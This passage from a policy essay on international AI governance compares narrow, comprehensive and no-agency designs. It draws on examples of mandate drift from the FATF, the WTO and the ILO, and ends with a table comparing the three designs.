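Governments also have to choose how many organizations should share the work. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked at the history of trade, environmental and other treaties and found good arguments for and against centralizing.

Separate organizations can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged manufacturers to replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Its members took almost three decades to agree on a correction. AI could produce a similar conflict. WAICO's functions include supporting open-source development, while a safety agency might want to keep some models from ever becoming open source.

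Having many organizations also costs small countries and campaign groups more, because they have to send people to every meeting. In about six weeks in the summer of 2026, AI executives met the G7's leaders in France, the UN held its first Global Dialogue in Geneva, and the UN's telecommunications agency held its own AI event, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). A small foreign ministry may have to choose among events that a large one can cover.

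A single organization is also slow to set up when many states take part. Cihon and colleagues compare two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to cut tariffs by 26 percent, but in the round that began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to cut them by 38 percent. Lobbyists have only one organization to influence, and if it fails, everything it handles fails together. It also has to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change limited its legal obligations so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval.

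Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that a badly designed one might be worse than many separate bodies. This somewhat supports a narrow agency, because pathogens, cyberattacks and loss of control all require people who can test models, while unemployment requires quite different skills.

Roberts and colleagues would mostly strengthen existing organizations. They describe AI as a set of loosely connected problems and argue that a central agency would need unprecedented powers to deal with all of them. They would rather have the existing organizations share information, align their goals and agree on who does what, with the OECD supplying expert advice for now. Their model is climate policy after the Copenhagen summit failed in 2009, when governments relied less on one central bargain and cities and companies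 took more action of their own.

The comparison with climate policy is weakest for catastrophic risks. The climate benefits even if only half the world's cities cut their emissions, but a single developer that doesn't test its models properly can release one that helps someone start an epidemic, even if others test theirs. Existing organizations have also achieved little through voluntary action. All 193 UNESCO members adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but by early 2023 fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO to put it into practice.

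### The case for having no agency

Some critics expect any AI agency to become a threat to freedom and would rather not create one. McBride and Thierer (2025) make this case most fully in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*. They argue that countries can't agree on what "safe" or "fair" AI means, and that limiting what AI systems can do could also restrict speech and access to knowledge. States would need deep access to each other's models and data to check compliance, and would be unlikely to grant it. In their view, authoritarian governments would therefore cheat while the United States fell behind.

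The verification objection is a serious one for both designs. The speech objection applies much more to a ban on persuasive models than to a ban on models that help make pathogens. When McBride and Thierer wrote in January 2025, they thought AI was unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats. If they were wrong, having no agency would be more dangerous than they assumed.

Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* better explains how an agency with weak powers could still do harm. It responds to a proposal by the researchers Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel for an international AI agency that might, among other things, study how to penalize the large-scale spread of misinformation. The agency could not punish anyone itself, but a president who wanted to silence a critic could claim that its experts, not he, had identified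 the misinformation. Marcus and Reuel proposed this work openly, so doing it would not be mandate drift, but a government could misuse a safety agency's findings about "dangerous" models in the same way, whatever the agency's charter said about speech.

Adam Thierer also objects to larger schemes in Technology Liberation Front's *Do We Need Global Government to Address AI Risk?* (2023). He recalls that the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted in 1951 that human life would probably end within the century unless a single government held all the major weapons. Thierer points out that Russell was wrong and that such a government would have been a danger in itself. The example is a good warning against giving one body too much power, but it doesn't show that states should do without treaties or a limited inspection agency, since they relied partly on both while avoiding nuclear war. Thierer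 himself accepts in R Street Institute's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* that treaties can help with some malicious uses.

Refusing to create an agency would not prevent expansion either. According to *Mapping global AI governance*, international organizations tend to deal with AI within frameworks they already have, so their mandates can expand without a new charter. Roberts and colleagues note that EU legislators relied on technical standards bodies to settle questions about values in the AI Act, although these bodies mainly exist to help companies sell the same product in many countries. The United States also suspended Fable 5 without an international agency.

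### Does a narrow mandate stay narrow?

People are already trying to widen narrow proposals. Ramos supports the frontier institution in the Call for Control, but she wants its evaluations to consider "AI's impact on people" as well as dangerous capabilities. Such impact could include almost everything she says the Security Council ignored. The Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* proposes a UN convention only for artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most kinds of work), but one of its aims is "equitable global benefit distribution". In 2024 Robinson, a member of The Elders, a group of former leaders, repeated the group's call for an international AI safety body. The group's current program, *Artificial Intelligence*, also lists misinformation, mass unemployment and inequality among AI's risks.

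These are only proposals, but existing organizations have faced the same pressure. Ramos praises the Financial Action Task Force as an example of governments moving quickly. The G7 countries created it in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its members added the financing of terrorism after the September 11, 2001, attacks, and later the financing of weapons of mass destruction. This was adaptation, because the members agreed to it openly. But they kept giving the task force new problems because it already knew how to trace illegal money and no other body did that as well.

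The WTO's history suggests that a mandate is easier to keep narrow when another organization can handle the issues left out. In the 1990s the United States and some European countries wanted the WTO to take up labor standards. Developing countries feared that rich countries would use the standards as an excuse to block their exports. Because the International Labour Organization already dealt with labor standards, opponents could reject the proposal without claiming that workers' rights didn't matter. In 1996 the WTO's members declared that the ILO was the competent body, and the WTO has largely stayed out of labor standards since.

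The WTO did take on intellectual property, although a UN agency already handled it. According to Cihon and colleagues, rich states had first moved the subject away from the UN's trade and development conference. Intellectual property probably got in because negotiators included it in the founding package, whereas adding labor standards later would have required existing members to agree. A separate organization therefore helps most when members can also block additions to the agency's mandate.

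An AI agency's members could refer complaints about jobs to the International Labour Organization and complaints about ethics to UNESCO. Both organizations are fairly weak, so the people affected might not be satisfied. No established body is responsible for AI-written election propaganda or for dividing up computing power, so demands about these are the most likely to reach the safety agency. States could create a fund for computing power, but many would rather leave political speech to national law. Keeping the agency out of political speech would therefore depend on a clear prohibition in its charter.

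A strong agency can also affect other subjects without taking them over. According to Cihon and colleagues, negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflict with WTO rules. A development bank might similarly decline to fund an open-source model because it expects the AI safety agency to object.

### Does a broad mandate weaken safety work?

A comprehensive agency could spend as much on safety as a narrow one, but it would need a much larger budget. Suppose a narrow agency spends $100 million a year on testing models. A comprehensive agency that divided its budget equally among five departments would need $500 million to do the same testing. If its members gave it $300 million, the testing department would get only $60 million. If each country had one vote, that department might well get less than an equal share, because most countries have no frontier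 developer.

Supporters of a broad mandate can reply that it would give the agency more legitimacy, and that governments are more likely to obey an agency they consider legitimate. Roberts and colleagues accept that a new UN body would have strong procedural legitimacy because member states would delegate authority to it. But that legitimacy depends on who takes part in decisions rather than on how many subjects the body covers. A narrow agency could give Bangladesh a vote on how to test frontier models without also running a jobs program.

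A vote in the agency may not be enough to persuade some governments to join. A government that worries more about unemployment than pathogens could see the agency as a service for rich countries, and developing countries have made access to technology one of their conditions for joining. A separate fund could provide some of that access.

### Three designs compared

All the ratings in this table are judgments rather than measurements, except the coverage rating for a single narrow agency, which follows from its charter.

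| Design | Exposure to drift | Coverage of harms | Likelihood that major powers join |
|---|---|---|---|
| One narrow agency | Medium to high (judgment) | Low, catastrophes only (from the charter) | Low to medium (judgment) |
| One comprehensive agency | Low for subjects, high for powers (judgment) | High on paper, probably much lower in practice (judgment) | Low for the United States, medium for China (judgment) |
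| A narrow agency beside separate bodies | Low to medium (judgment) | Medium, depending on the other bodies (judgment) | Low to medium, but the best of the three (judgment) |

A comprehensive agency would have few new subjects to expand into, because its members would already have accepted most of them. The danger is that its initially weak powers would grow. A narrow agency on its own would instead start with strong powers and face constant requests to use them on other subjects.

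The ratings for membership are based mainly on what governments have said. American officials reject global governance of AI but have been willing to discuss particular security threats. China wants any arrangement to include development, but it already has WAICO for that and might not insist that the safety agency cover it too. The third design does best because each country could join the safety agency without joining the bodies it dislikes. None of the three designs rates above medium for the United States, because it has not agreed to let any international agency inspect its frontier models.

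A narrow agency alongside separate bodies would also require the least change. Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that many people already expected several overlapping AI institutions rather than a single agency. But these institutions would not coordinate automatically. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a July dialogue agreed on the need for deliberate mapping and coordination.

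WAICO might promote an open-source model that the safety agency considered dangerous, and somebody would have to settle the dispute. If the safety agency could overrule WAICO on anything connected with AI, it would be close to a comprehensive agency. Its members could instead let it overrule other bodies only when a model met the charter's test for catastrophic harm, and leave the remaining disputes to governments.
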